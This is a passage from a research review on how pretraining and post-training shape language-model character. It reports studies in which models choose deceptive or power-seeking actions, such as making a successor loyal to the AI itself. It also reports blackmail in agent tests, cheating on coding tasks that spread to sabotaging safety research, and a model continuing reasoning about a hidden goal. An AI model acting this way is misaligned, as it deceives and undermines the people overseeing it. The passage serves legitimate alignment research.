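The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the training text and took forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. The team tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with one good and one bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The team generated documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the rest to see whether the effect would extend to scenarios without matching documents.

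They then gave every model the same post-training, using the SFT and DPO data from Olmo 3. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action in the scenarios that had matching documents. It also includes two models that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training, "AI assistant" prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
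|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |

In the headline comparison, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time before post-training and 34 percent after, while the alignment model stayed at 9 percent. But the 34 percent comes from a prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, while the base model's prompt had told it only that it was an AI. With the "AI assistant" prompt, which is closer to the base model's, the unfiltered model's rate fell only to 41 percent. With either prompt, the same post-training left two models of the same design at least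 24 points apart, which is hard to explain if post-training decides a model's character.

The difference extended to the scenarios without matching documents, where the unfiltered base model chose the bad action 40 percent of the time and the alignment model 6 percent. After post-training, with the longer prompt, the rates were 31 and 7 percent.

The misalignment model is much harder to explain on this view. Before post-training it was slightly worse than the unfiltered model, but after identical post-training it was clearly better, at 21 percent against 34. If post-training only weakened the base models' tendencies, the gap should have shrunk, not reversed. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen many examples of a bad behavior may represent that behavior more clearly, which would make the behavior easier to remove in post-training.

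The result could also have more mundane causes. The team trained each version only once, and the unfiltered model used a pretraining checkpoint from an earlier project. The unfiltered model was also the most prone to choosing an answer by its position. The team presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent however well-behaved it was. This position bias may explain some of the unfiltered model's apparent misalignment.

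The midtraining-only models provide a better comparison because they started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the unfiltered model. In this group, the order stayed the same after post-training, with the model given misalignment documents still the worst and the one given alignment documents still the best. Post-training cut the gap between them by a little over half, from 61 points to between 27 and 29, depending on the prompt. This is the best evidence in the study that later training weakens a base model's tendencies without removing them.

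The recipe may have done so little because Olmo 3's safety data mostly trains a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests from users, while the scenarios are about an AI's own deception and pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why the alignment model got slightly worse on some tests after post-training. Examples that dealt directly with deception might have made the models behave more alike.

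It is also unclear how much a multiple-choice test reveals about character. The models only had to choose a letter, and many of the synthetic documents described an AI facing nearly the same choice. A model could learn that the AI in these documents usually picks the honest option without becoming more honest in a long conversation or when using tools. Fictional stories about good AIs, which were less like the test, had a much weaker effect. The team acknowledges that the models were too small for realistic tests of agents.

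Good pretraining also didn't protect models against harmful fine-tuning. The team trained the four main models on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. This happened to all four, including the alignment model, and none was consistently less affected than the others.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a more capable model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the alignment documents, another on the same amount of the misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then had the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions,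 with no safety training.

On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents usually led to similar scores. The exceptions were a blackmail test, where the model given alignment documents did better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the model given misalignment documents did better. On agentic tests, including some that rewarded cheating on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

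This weakens the case for alignment pretraining as a method, but it is weaker evidence about whether the base persists. All three copies shared the same original pretraining, which was far larger than the 340 million tokens of added documents, so someone who believes that the base model determines the character would expect them to behave alike. The result does show that a difference introduced late in pretraining can mostly disappear from realistic behavior, even when later training includes nothing designed to remove it.

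Baines and colleagues also found that training on documents had less effect on models' behavior after reinforcement learning than after SFT. In their shipping experiment, one model was trained on documents about the fair-dealing charter and a control model on unrelated text. Both were then trained to assign crews, using examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. After SFT, the charter model followed the charter 34 points more often than the control when the two conflicted. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. Versions that reasoned before answering still knew the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word before choosing the cheaper crew.

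At least one large company has reported a positive result. Anthropic found that training Claude on documents about its constitution improved its behavior as an agent and that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. However, Anthropic's later SFT examples taught the same constitution, so they supported the documents. Baines and colleagues found that documents helped most in this situation, when the later examples fully demonstrated the intended behavior.

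Geodesic Research, which led the original alignment pretraining work, has also become more cautious. It now says the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when companies apply their full post-training. It is now studying whether better midtraining and early SFT can keep a model well-behaved through long reinforcement learning on agentic tasks.

### The claim that models spring back

Tice and colleagues were partly motivated by an earlier, stronger claim that models actively return to their pretraining behavior when trained further. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) called this property elasticity.

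Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a dataset well can also store it in less space. They derive that when a model trained on a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset receives a little new data, its fit to each old dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, the model loses its fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to a stiff spring joined to a soft one, where the soft spring stretches more when someone pulls on the pair.

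The derivation assumes that the model fits all three datasets together. In practice, the datasets are used in sequence, and the pretraining data is usually absent from the later stages, so the order can matter much more than the amount. Baines and colleagues reversed their shipping model's usual choice with 164 contrary examples, even though the charter documents contained more than 2,000 times as much data. In the reverse experiment, a few charter examples overcame documents that favored profit, so a preference for profit left over from pretraining can't explain the result.

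In one of their experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each to imitate the others' answers. Training toward an earlier checkpoint produced a lower loss than training toward a later one in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. They take this as evidence that models resist alignment. But the two directions used different answers as targets, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict. Some of the differences in loss were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

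In another experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster before leveling off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The team interprets this as a rebound toward the base model. However, training on unsafe answers also teaches unsafe behavior, so the experiment can't show whether the models were returning to old behavior or learning new behavior.

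Harmless data is a better test because it doesn't itself train a model to behave badly. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' choices in the AI scenarios stayed at about the level they had reached after post-training, whereas the choices of elastic models should have drifted back toward those of their base models. This doesn't rule out drift in other behaviors, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safety.

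The content of the new data also seems to matter. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the elasticity theory but adds that some examples cause much more reversion than others, especially those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would say. *Representational Inertia* (2026) supports the view with a different kind of evidence. It reports that models from thirteen pairs of checkpoints returned to their earlier behavior when researchers replaced some of their internal activations with those of the model before fine-tuning. This shows that the old behavior can still be restored, but not that ordinary training would restore it.

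A later theory explains rebound without any special pull toward pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, divide the effect of SFT into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force that depends on the model's current behavior. Let p be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and let c measure how concentrated its probability is on a few answers. In the simplest case, where c is the same for aligned and unaligned answers, the rebound force is

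−p × c + (1 − p) × c = (1 − 2p) × c

The force is −0.8c for a model that gives aligned answers 90 percent of the time, which pushes it toward worse behavior, and +0.8c for one that gives them 10 percent of the time, which pushes it toward better behavior. The formula doesn't include the base model's rate of aligned answers. The force is stronger when c is larger, as it tends to be after training on a narrow range of answers.

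Huang and colleagues found reversals in both directions in experiments on safety, sentiment and the broad misbehavior that follows narrow harmful training. They also found that a model whose safety training had worn off relearned safe behavior much faster than it had first learned it. So fine-tuning had left a lasting trace that no longer showed in the model's answers, as the base view says pretraining does.

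## The view that the base fills in what the recipe leaves open

On the third view, later training determines the behavior that its data demonstrate, and the base model's defaults determine the rest. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, models' opinions followed the fine-tuning data. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, models' choices about deception and power-seeking largely followed the pretraining text. Neither of the first two views fits both findings. On the third view, the results differ because the later training data covered the opinions but hardly touched the choices.

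The view starts from underspecification, the limit of the SFT argument noted earlier. Fitting a dataset doesn't settle how a model behaves outside it. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) demonstrates this with 278 models that differed only in the random seeds of their pretraining. After fine-tuning on the same task, the median model reached 89 percent accuracy on cases like those in the data. Only 15 of the 278 generalized well to other cases, and the models that never generalized had fitted the data just as well. The researchers also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, with the examples in different orders, and found that the pretraining seed mattered most. The study measured accuracy on one task, not character. But if the pretraining seed alone can have this effect, two companies' base models could easily behave differently wherever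 the same alignment training leaves behavior open.

### One character out of many

*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), offers a theory that predicts what a model will do where its training leaves the behavior open, which underspecification alone doesn't. To predict text well, a model has to predict how the people in it will speak and act. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers.

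In its formal version, *The Persona Selection Model* describes a base model as holding a probability distribution over possible Assistants. Each training example, a prompt x with a response y, counts as evidence. Characters likely to give that response gain weight, and characters unlikely to give it lose weight. For a character c, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

P(c | data) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × P(y₂ | x₂, c) × …

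P(c) is the weight the base model gives the character before training. If two characters are equally likely to give every response in the dataset, the remaining terms are the same for both, so their relative weight after training is the same as it was in the base model.

Suppose that a recipe teaches politeness and contains nothing about how to react when a user keeps rejecting the assistant's answers. With invented numbers, the weights of four characters in two base models might be:

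| Character | Base A | Base B | Base A after training | Base B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, stays calm | 45% | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Polite, becomes distressed | 5% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Rude, stays calm | 30% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Rude, becomes distressed | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Both assistants end up polite, but B is four times as likely to become distressed. Testing the base models for distress wouldn't have revealed this difference, because both start at 25 percent. The base models differ in which traits go together. In A the distressed characters are mostly rude, so training removes them, while in B they are mostly polite, so training keeps them.

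The theory therefore predicts that models trained with the same recipe will converge on the traits it trains, and can diverge on other traits only if their base models associate traits differently. Two base models that learned from much the same web text could fill in those other traits the same way.

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which training changed behavior that the training examples didn't cover. Marks and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States had 38 states. *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary from Anthropic, describes another in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. The wider misbehavior disappeared when researchers asked for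 cheating in the training prompts, since a character who cheats on request isn't necessarily malicious. Underspecification alone would predict neither result. The bird names, for example, leave the number of states open, and the base model would presumably say 50 by default.

A stranger example of a default comes from Claude Opus 4. Researchers wrote the start of its private reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this particular goal.

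Alignment training probably does more than select from what the base model already contains. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that assistants have some internal features that their base models lack, although these made up less than 1 percent of the total in one study. The new features often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. If recipes create some of the features used for refusing, the base model may matter less for refusals than for other traits.

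### What would count against it

The persona selection model is hard to refute, partly because it is a weak claim. It allows the Assistant to vary with context, the language model to slip out of character, and other influences to affect behavior. Marks and colleagues accept that behavior wildly unlike any person's or fictional character's would count against it. But when a language model treats 9.11 as larger than 9.9, they attribute the mistake to limited ability, comparing the model to an author who writes a clever character badly.

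A reader on the forum LessWrong made a related objection to *The Persona Selection Model*. Researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code made it express malicious aims. Under the theory, this happens because people who plant security holes tend to be malicious. The reader pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. One of the paper's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberate, not careless, and that the theory could hardly have explained the opposite of the bird-name result. The reader mostly conceded the point about birds but still wanted predictions made before the results were known.

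Comparing base models is one way to make such predictions. The theory would lose support if models stayed far apart on a trait that the data had demonstrated many times, or if base models with different defaults became alike on a trait that the data didn't touch. To test this, researchers need an independent way to tell which traits the data didn't touch. Otherwise, a defender of the theory can explain any unexpected convergence by saying that the data covered the trait after all.

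Models from different families behave in surprisingly similar ways beyond their training data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* compared five models' results on trained and untrained prompts. For each of 14 pairs of domains, such as medical and sports advice, the results of all five lay close to the same line. When the researchers fitted the lines without one model and used them to predict its results, the median R² (1 for perfect prediction) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

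OLMo 3 was the clearest exception. When trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports, it carried the behavior over to medical questions much less than the other models did, with a slope of 0.16 against 0.39 to 0.66. For example, if 10 percent of the medical advice was unsafe to begin with, and more training raised the rate of unsafe sports advice from 50 to 84 percent, the medical rate would rise to about 13 percent in OLMo and to between 19 and 27 percent in the other models. The difference could come from OLMo's pretraining or its earlier assistant training.

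Under the persona selection model, the lines are shared because the models learned similar associations between traits from similar text. That is plausible, but the recipe view explains the lines just as well.

OpenAI's midtraining experiment is harder to reconcile with the third view. The later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning, and seemed to leave open the models' attitudes toward people and oversight. Yet the effects of the midtraining documents mostly disappeared in realistic tests. OpenAI also found that scores on every chat-based alignment test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics and code may therefore affect character more than its subject matter suggests, although the effects may also have disappeared because the amount of midtraining text was small.

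A base model's defaults can also be traced question by question within one model family. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on narrow sets of bad advice, then scored how harmless their answers were to 1,414 everyday questions. These scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the pretrained model's scores on the same questions, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation between questions. In some tests, the models' internal activations before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation. But different datasets produced different patterns of harm from the same starting model. So the starting model influences where bad behavior appears, and so do the fine-tuning data, even on questions the data don't cover.

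### Gemini after its first stage of training

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tested the competing explanations on the company's own models in two informal research updates. The first, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), examined which stage of training produces Gemini's safety-related behavior. The team applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other later stages.

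The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task that the model could pass by gaming a timer. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users and had another model look for particular behaviors. The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly throughout. The team had expected the later stages to matter more, and they caution that other companies' models may differ. One reader suggested that Google's safety training during reinforcement learning might simply be weak.

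The result compares training stages rather than base models. Each SFT-only model shares its base model and SFT data with the production model beside it, so the comparison can only show the effect of later training. The two would match if Gemini's character came entirely from pretraining, and also if it came entirely from the SFT data. The title credits SFT, but in the text Google DeepMind more carefully attributes the behavior to pretraining and SFT combined. Another reader asked how much each contributes. Answering that requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

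The result did make that experiment easier to run. If most of Gemini's safety-related behavior is present after SFT, researchers can study where it comes from by repeating SFT alone. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes both updates as part of a program that works with the Gemini teams to change production training.

### The same prompts, answered by different teachers

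The second update, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), began with a practical problem. Developers can try to remove an unwanted trait by deleting the SFT examples that show it, but Google DeepMind found that this often works surprisingly poorly. The team chose three traits that Gemini has after SFT and Olmo 3 lacks:

- date confusion, or doubting that the year is really 2026, tested with 800 requests to summarize documents from that year
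- blackmail, in a highly contrived test of a model working as an agent
- negative emotion, scored from 0 to 10 while a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong

To find the source of each trait, the team used a method they call post-training diffing, which swaps parts of one training pipeline for parts of another. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and made four versions of the dataset. One kept Olmo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others had new responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. They trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each version. Since the base model and the prompts stayed the same, any difference between the results came from the responses or from chance.

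Date confusion depended on the teacher, even though it sounds like a trait that would come from the base model, whose pretraining text was mostly written before the date it is asked to accept. The Flash base remained confused after training on Gemini's responses but largely stopped being confused after training on any other teacher's. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

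The students also picked up blackmail from their teachers, though the match was less close. A small share of Gemini responses was enough to cause it. The students blackmailed more often than their teachers did, but scored lower than them on date confusion, so they didn't copy their teachers' traits to the same degree.

The team traced much of the blackmail to role-play. In 540 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini or Olmo role-played in its response, and these responses largely determined whether the student would blackmail. Gemini role-plays readily, and the team thinks that a student that learns to do the same treats the blackmail test as another role. Using Gemini's responses for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where one of the two models had refused, also increased blackmail.

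Olmo is a poor reference point for this trait because it may be too weak to attempt blackmail. Its written reasoning almost never mentioned the opportunity. This doesn't undermine the comparison between teachers, which used the more capable Flash base throughout. After training on Olmo's responses, Flash mentioned the opportunity only slightly less often than with other teachers, and when it did, it was less likely to act on it than with any other teacher.

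### Why deleting the examples didn't work

For date confusion, the important examples were the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, even though Gemini had written all the other responses. Deleting the prompts from Gemini's dataset had almost no effect. Using Gemini's responses to these prompts in an otherwise Olmo dataset produced date confusion, while deleting the prompts from Olmo's dataset didn't.

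A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose that the responses to date prompts push a model 4 points toward or away from the trait, that all the other responses together push it 2 points, and that the trait appears when the total is above zero. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce all six results:

| Dataset | Date prompts | Other prompts | Total | Trait appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
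| All Gemini responses | +4 | +2 | +6 | Yes |
| Gemini, date prompts deleted | 0 | +2 | +2 | Yes |
| Gemini, with Olmo's responses to date prompts | −4 | +2 | −2 | No |
| All Olmo responses | −4 | −2 | −6 | No |
| Olmo, date prompts deleted | 0 | −2 | −2 | No |
| Olmo, with Gemini's responses to date prompts | +4 | −2 | +2 | Yes |

Deleting examples removes the strongest push toward the trait without replacing it, so the weaker push from the remaining responses decides the outcome. Swapping the responses adds a push in the opposite direction. In real training, the change is more gradual than this threshold implies, as the smooth rise in date confusion shows.

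The sum doesn't explain why Gemini's other responses should push toward date confusion at all. Google DeepMind's team set out seven possible reasons why filtering fails, and their results for date confusion and blackmail eliminate several of them:

| Possible explanation | How it would work | Verdict for date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the trait, which then spread | Still possible |
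| Subliminal learning | A teacher passes on traits through unrelated data to a student that started from the same weights | Unlikely, because the Gemini teacher and student started from different weights |
| Persona learned in pretraining | The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts what its pretraining text taught it about Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
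| Persona implied by the SFT responses | Even the filtered responses suggest a character that has the trait | Still possible |
| Underspecification | The prompts don't cover the trait, so the base model's default shows | Rejected, because the responses changed the trait while the prompts stayed the same |
| Odd prompts | Certain prompts distort the model's behavior whatever the responses | Rejected for the same reason |
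| Trait fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce it | Rejected, because other teachers' responses removed it |

The two remaining explanations are hard to tell apart. A response that mentions no date could still contain a faint trace of Gemini's skepticism, or it could merely sound like an assistant that would be skeptical. The persona selection model would predict the second. The team does not decide between them.

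Either way, these two traits count against a simple version of the third view. The teachers' responses determined both traits, even though Olmo's prompts were a general collection, not lessons about the calendar or blackmail. A developer could reasonably have assumed that such prompts left both traits to the base model.

### The trait that didn't follow the teacher

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Google DeepMind's team replaced Gemini's SFT data with Olmo's prompts, and by about the same amount whichever teacher wrote the responses. So something specific to Gemini's own SFT data seems to raise it. The team isn't sure whether Gemini's prompts leave the behavior open or some of them draw out frustrated responses that the model then learns to imitate.

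Swapping teachers also provides the independent check that the third view needs. If a trait stays the same whichever teacher writes the responses, the responses probably don't determine it. On Olmo's prompts, negative emotion stayed the same across teachers, so the third view predicts that different base models may differ on it. Consistent with this, the Gemini base still showed significantly more negative emotion than the Olmo base after training on Olmo's data.

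This is the best evidence for the third view in either update, but it is one difference between two models. The team trained the Gemini base on a sample of 10,000 prompts, while the update describes the Olmo model as trained on the Olmo SFT mixture, so the amount of training may also have differed. The team also didn't train the Olmo base on Gemini's responses. Without that fourth combination of base and teacher, nobody can calculate whether the teacher's influence depends on the base model.

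However, in an earlier study of the same trait, *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) repeatedly rejected models' answers to ordinary questions and to puzzles, some of them impossible. After eight turns, more than 70 percent of conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, showed strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1 percent for every model tested from outside Google. Gemma's most extreme responses degenerated into capital letters and crying emojis.

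Soligo and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. To get comparable text, they gave each model the beginning of a response, reworded to hide Gemma's style, and scored what it wrote next. The three base models were broadly similar. On text questions, 14 percent of the OLMo base model's continuations were strongly negative, compared with 8 percent for Gemma's and 5 percent for Qwen's. Instruction tuning made Gemma more emotional and Qwen and OLMo less so.

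That seems to put the cause in the recipe, whereas the Gemini result puts part of it in the base. Both findings can be true, because Gemma and Gemini are different models, and Gemini 3's pretraining text may include reports of earlier Gemini models despairing over failed coding tasks. Base models with similar average rates of distress can also respond differently to the same training, as in the table of polite and rude characters. Testing this would require training the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo base models with the same recipe, but Soligo and colleagues compared versions trained with each developer's own recipe.

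They did show that a recipe can easily determine a trait when it targets that trait directly. They trained Gemma with DPO on 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles, each with one calm response and one frustrated one. Strongly frustrated responses fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent across their tests, including on kinds of questions the pairs didn't cover.

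## Whether preference training closes the gap between bases

Training on the 280 pairs made Gemma calm, but that result can't show whether preference training would make two different models equally calm. It should if the recipe view is right. But most preference training, unlike SFT, penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and the heavier the penalty, the more of the original difference between two models should remain.

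### What the KL penalty preserves

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

This is the average reward minus the KL divergence from the starting model, with τ as the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so training can only move probability from one response to another. At the maximum, no such move helps, which means that the derivative with respect to π(y) is the same for every response:

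r(y) − τ (log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / τ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training keeps the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that depends on the reward.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rewrites the objective as τ log Z minus τ times the KL divergence between the model and this solution. That divergence is zero only at the solution, so the solution is the only maximum. This training moves a model toward a reweighted version of its starting point, whereas SFT moves it toward the dataset.

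Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula has the same form as the rule in *The Persona Selection Model* but applies to responses instead of characters.

For any two responses a and b, dividing one probability by the other removes Z and leaves

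log[π(a) / π(b)] = log[π₀(a) / π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / τ

The left side is the log-odds of a against b after training. The reward term on the right doesn't depend on the starting model, so the same reward shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. Training therefore doesn't change the difference between two models' log-odds.

Suppose two models answer the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with either "Freedom" or "Love". Model A gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.6 and "Love" 0.4, while model B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A developer trains both with τ = 1 and a reward that is higher by 1 for "Love". In model A, multiplying 0.4 by e (about 2.72) gives 1.09, so the new probability of "Love" is 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.6), or about 0.64. The same calculation for model B gives about 0.92. The odds of "Love" are six times as high in B as in A, both before and after training.

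The table repeats the calculation for weaker penalties.

| | "Love" in A | "Love" in B | Odds of "Love" in A | Odds of "Love" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 80% | 0.67 | 4 |
| τ = 1 | 64% | 92% | 1.8 | 10.9 |
| τ = 0.5 | 83% | 97% | 4.9 | 29.6 |
| τ = 0.25 | 97.3% | 99.5% | 36 | 218 |
| τ = 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.999% | 14,700 | 88,100 |

The sixfold difference remains in every row, but by the last row no user would notice it. The effect of training depends on the size of the reward difference relative to τ. When it is large, the models become practically identical, as the recipe view predicts. When two responses earn the same reward, each model keeps its starting odds exactly, as the third view predicts for anything the recipe leaves open. Between these extremes, both the reward and the starting odds affect how the models respond.

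Equal shifts in log-odds can produce very unequal changes in percentages. With τ = 1, "Love" rises by 24 points in model A and by 12 in model B, so a crossed experiment that measured percentages would show an interaction even though the reward affected both models equally. Preference training can also widen the gap in percentages between two models. If a behavior appears in 2 percent of one model's answers and 11 percent of another's, a reward difference of 3τ raises it to 29 percent in the first and 71 percent in the second, which widens the gap from 9 points to 42.

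A better reward model wouldn't solve this. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the starting model's preferences carry over even if the reward represents human preferences perfectly. In the standard statistical model of preferences, if the reward for "Love" is 1 higher than the reward for "Freedom", people choose "Love" 73 percent of the time. After training with τ = 1, model A chooses it 64 percent of the time and model B 92 percent. Only a model that initially gave the two words equal probability would match the human figure.

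Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which removes the starting model from the solution. Both models would then answer "Love" 73 percent of the time. But in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this produced a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. They suggest that the reward model had rewarded meaningless text. The difference was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48. Their final version brings the starting model back for any response to which it gives a low probability. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 percent in Llama and 41 percent in the smaller model, so much of the mismatch remained. The starting model is hard to remove from the objective because it helps keep the text fluent.

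### When the gap should close anyway

Developers sometimes use a weak penalty or none. Korbak and colleagues show that without a penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward. Two models trained on the same reward would then give the same answer, unless several responses tied for the highest reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large reasoning training runs that worked well without a KL penalty. In one, the developers removed it on the grounds that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

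Dropping the penalty may change less than the formula implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance, and that PPO limits the size of each step anyway. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends toward the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, even without a penalty, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. The experiments concerned new skills and forgetting, not character, but the same tendency would preserve some differences between models even at τ = 0.

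Real training can also stop well short of the optimum, and two models may approach it at different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses the starting model is likely to produce. The minimum time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. In the two-word example, the variance is 0.24 for model A and 0.16 for model B. For a model that answers "Love" only 1 percent of the time, it is about 0.01, because the model rarely produces the word that the reward favors. A reward model that quickly changes one model's behavior can therefore take a very long time to change another's. Some of the proofs use a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each response, but experiments on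 language models with up to 8 billion parameters support the theory.

The equal shift is also exact only for individual responses, while character consists of broad kinds of response. Suppose a reward model scores warm refusals highly and curt ones poorly. If model A's refusals are mostly curt and model B's are mostly warm, the same reward will increase refusals more in B. The gap between their overall refusal rates could grow or shrink, depending on which model refused more to begin with.

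DPO has no separate reward model, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same objective. DPO treats τ log[π(y) / π₀(y)] as the reward and adjusts the model until this quantity accounts for the preferences in the data. If the data showed people choosing "Love" 73 percent of the time, DPO at τ = 1 would take models A and B to the same 0.64 and 0.92. Most datasets don't contain such percentages, however. They usually include each pair once, with one response marked as better. A sufficiently flexible model can then keep lowering the loss by making that response ever more likely relative to the other, so the result depends on when training stops.

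The choice of preference pairs may help explain why the three models in open character training became so similar. The rejected answers were each student's own, so Llama, Qwen and Gemma didn't receive the same reward. This could close a gap between the models that a shared set of pairs would have preserved.

Finally, π₀ is usually the model after SFT, not the base model, so preference training can only preserve the differences that SFT leaves. In the midtraining comparison from *Alignment Pretraining*, SFT and DPO together reduced a 32-fold difference in the odds of choosing the bad action to a three- to fivefold difference, a larger reduction than the formula allows for DPO alone.

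### Reward models that inherit a preference

In the calculation so far, both models receive the same reward. But a reward model is a language model with an added layer that outputs a score. As Rafailov and colleagues note, developers often build it from their own SFT model, so a developer who re-runs a recipe on a new base may also build a new reward model. If the new reward model inherits preferences from the base, the same preference data will produce a different reward.

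Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had compared two reward models from one developer, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, both trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version rated variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version rated variations of "Freedom" highest.

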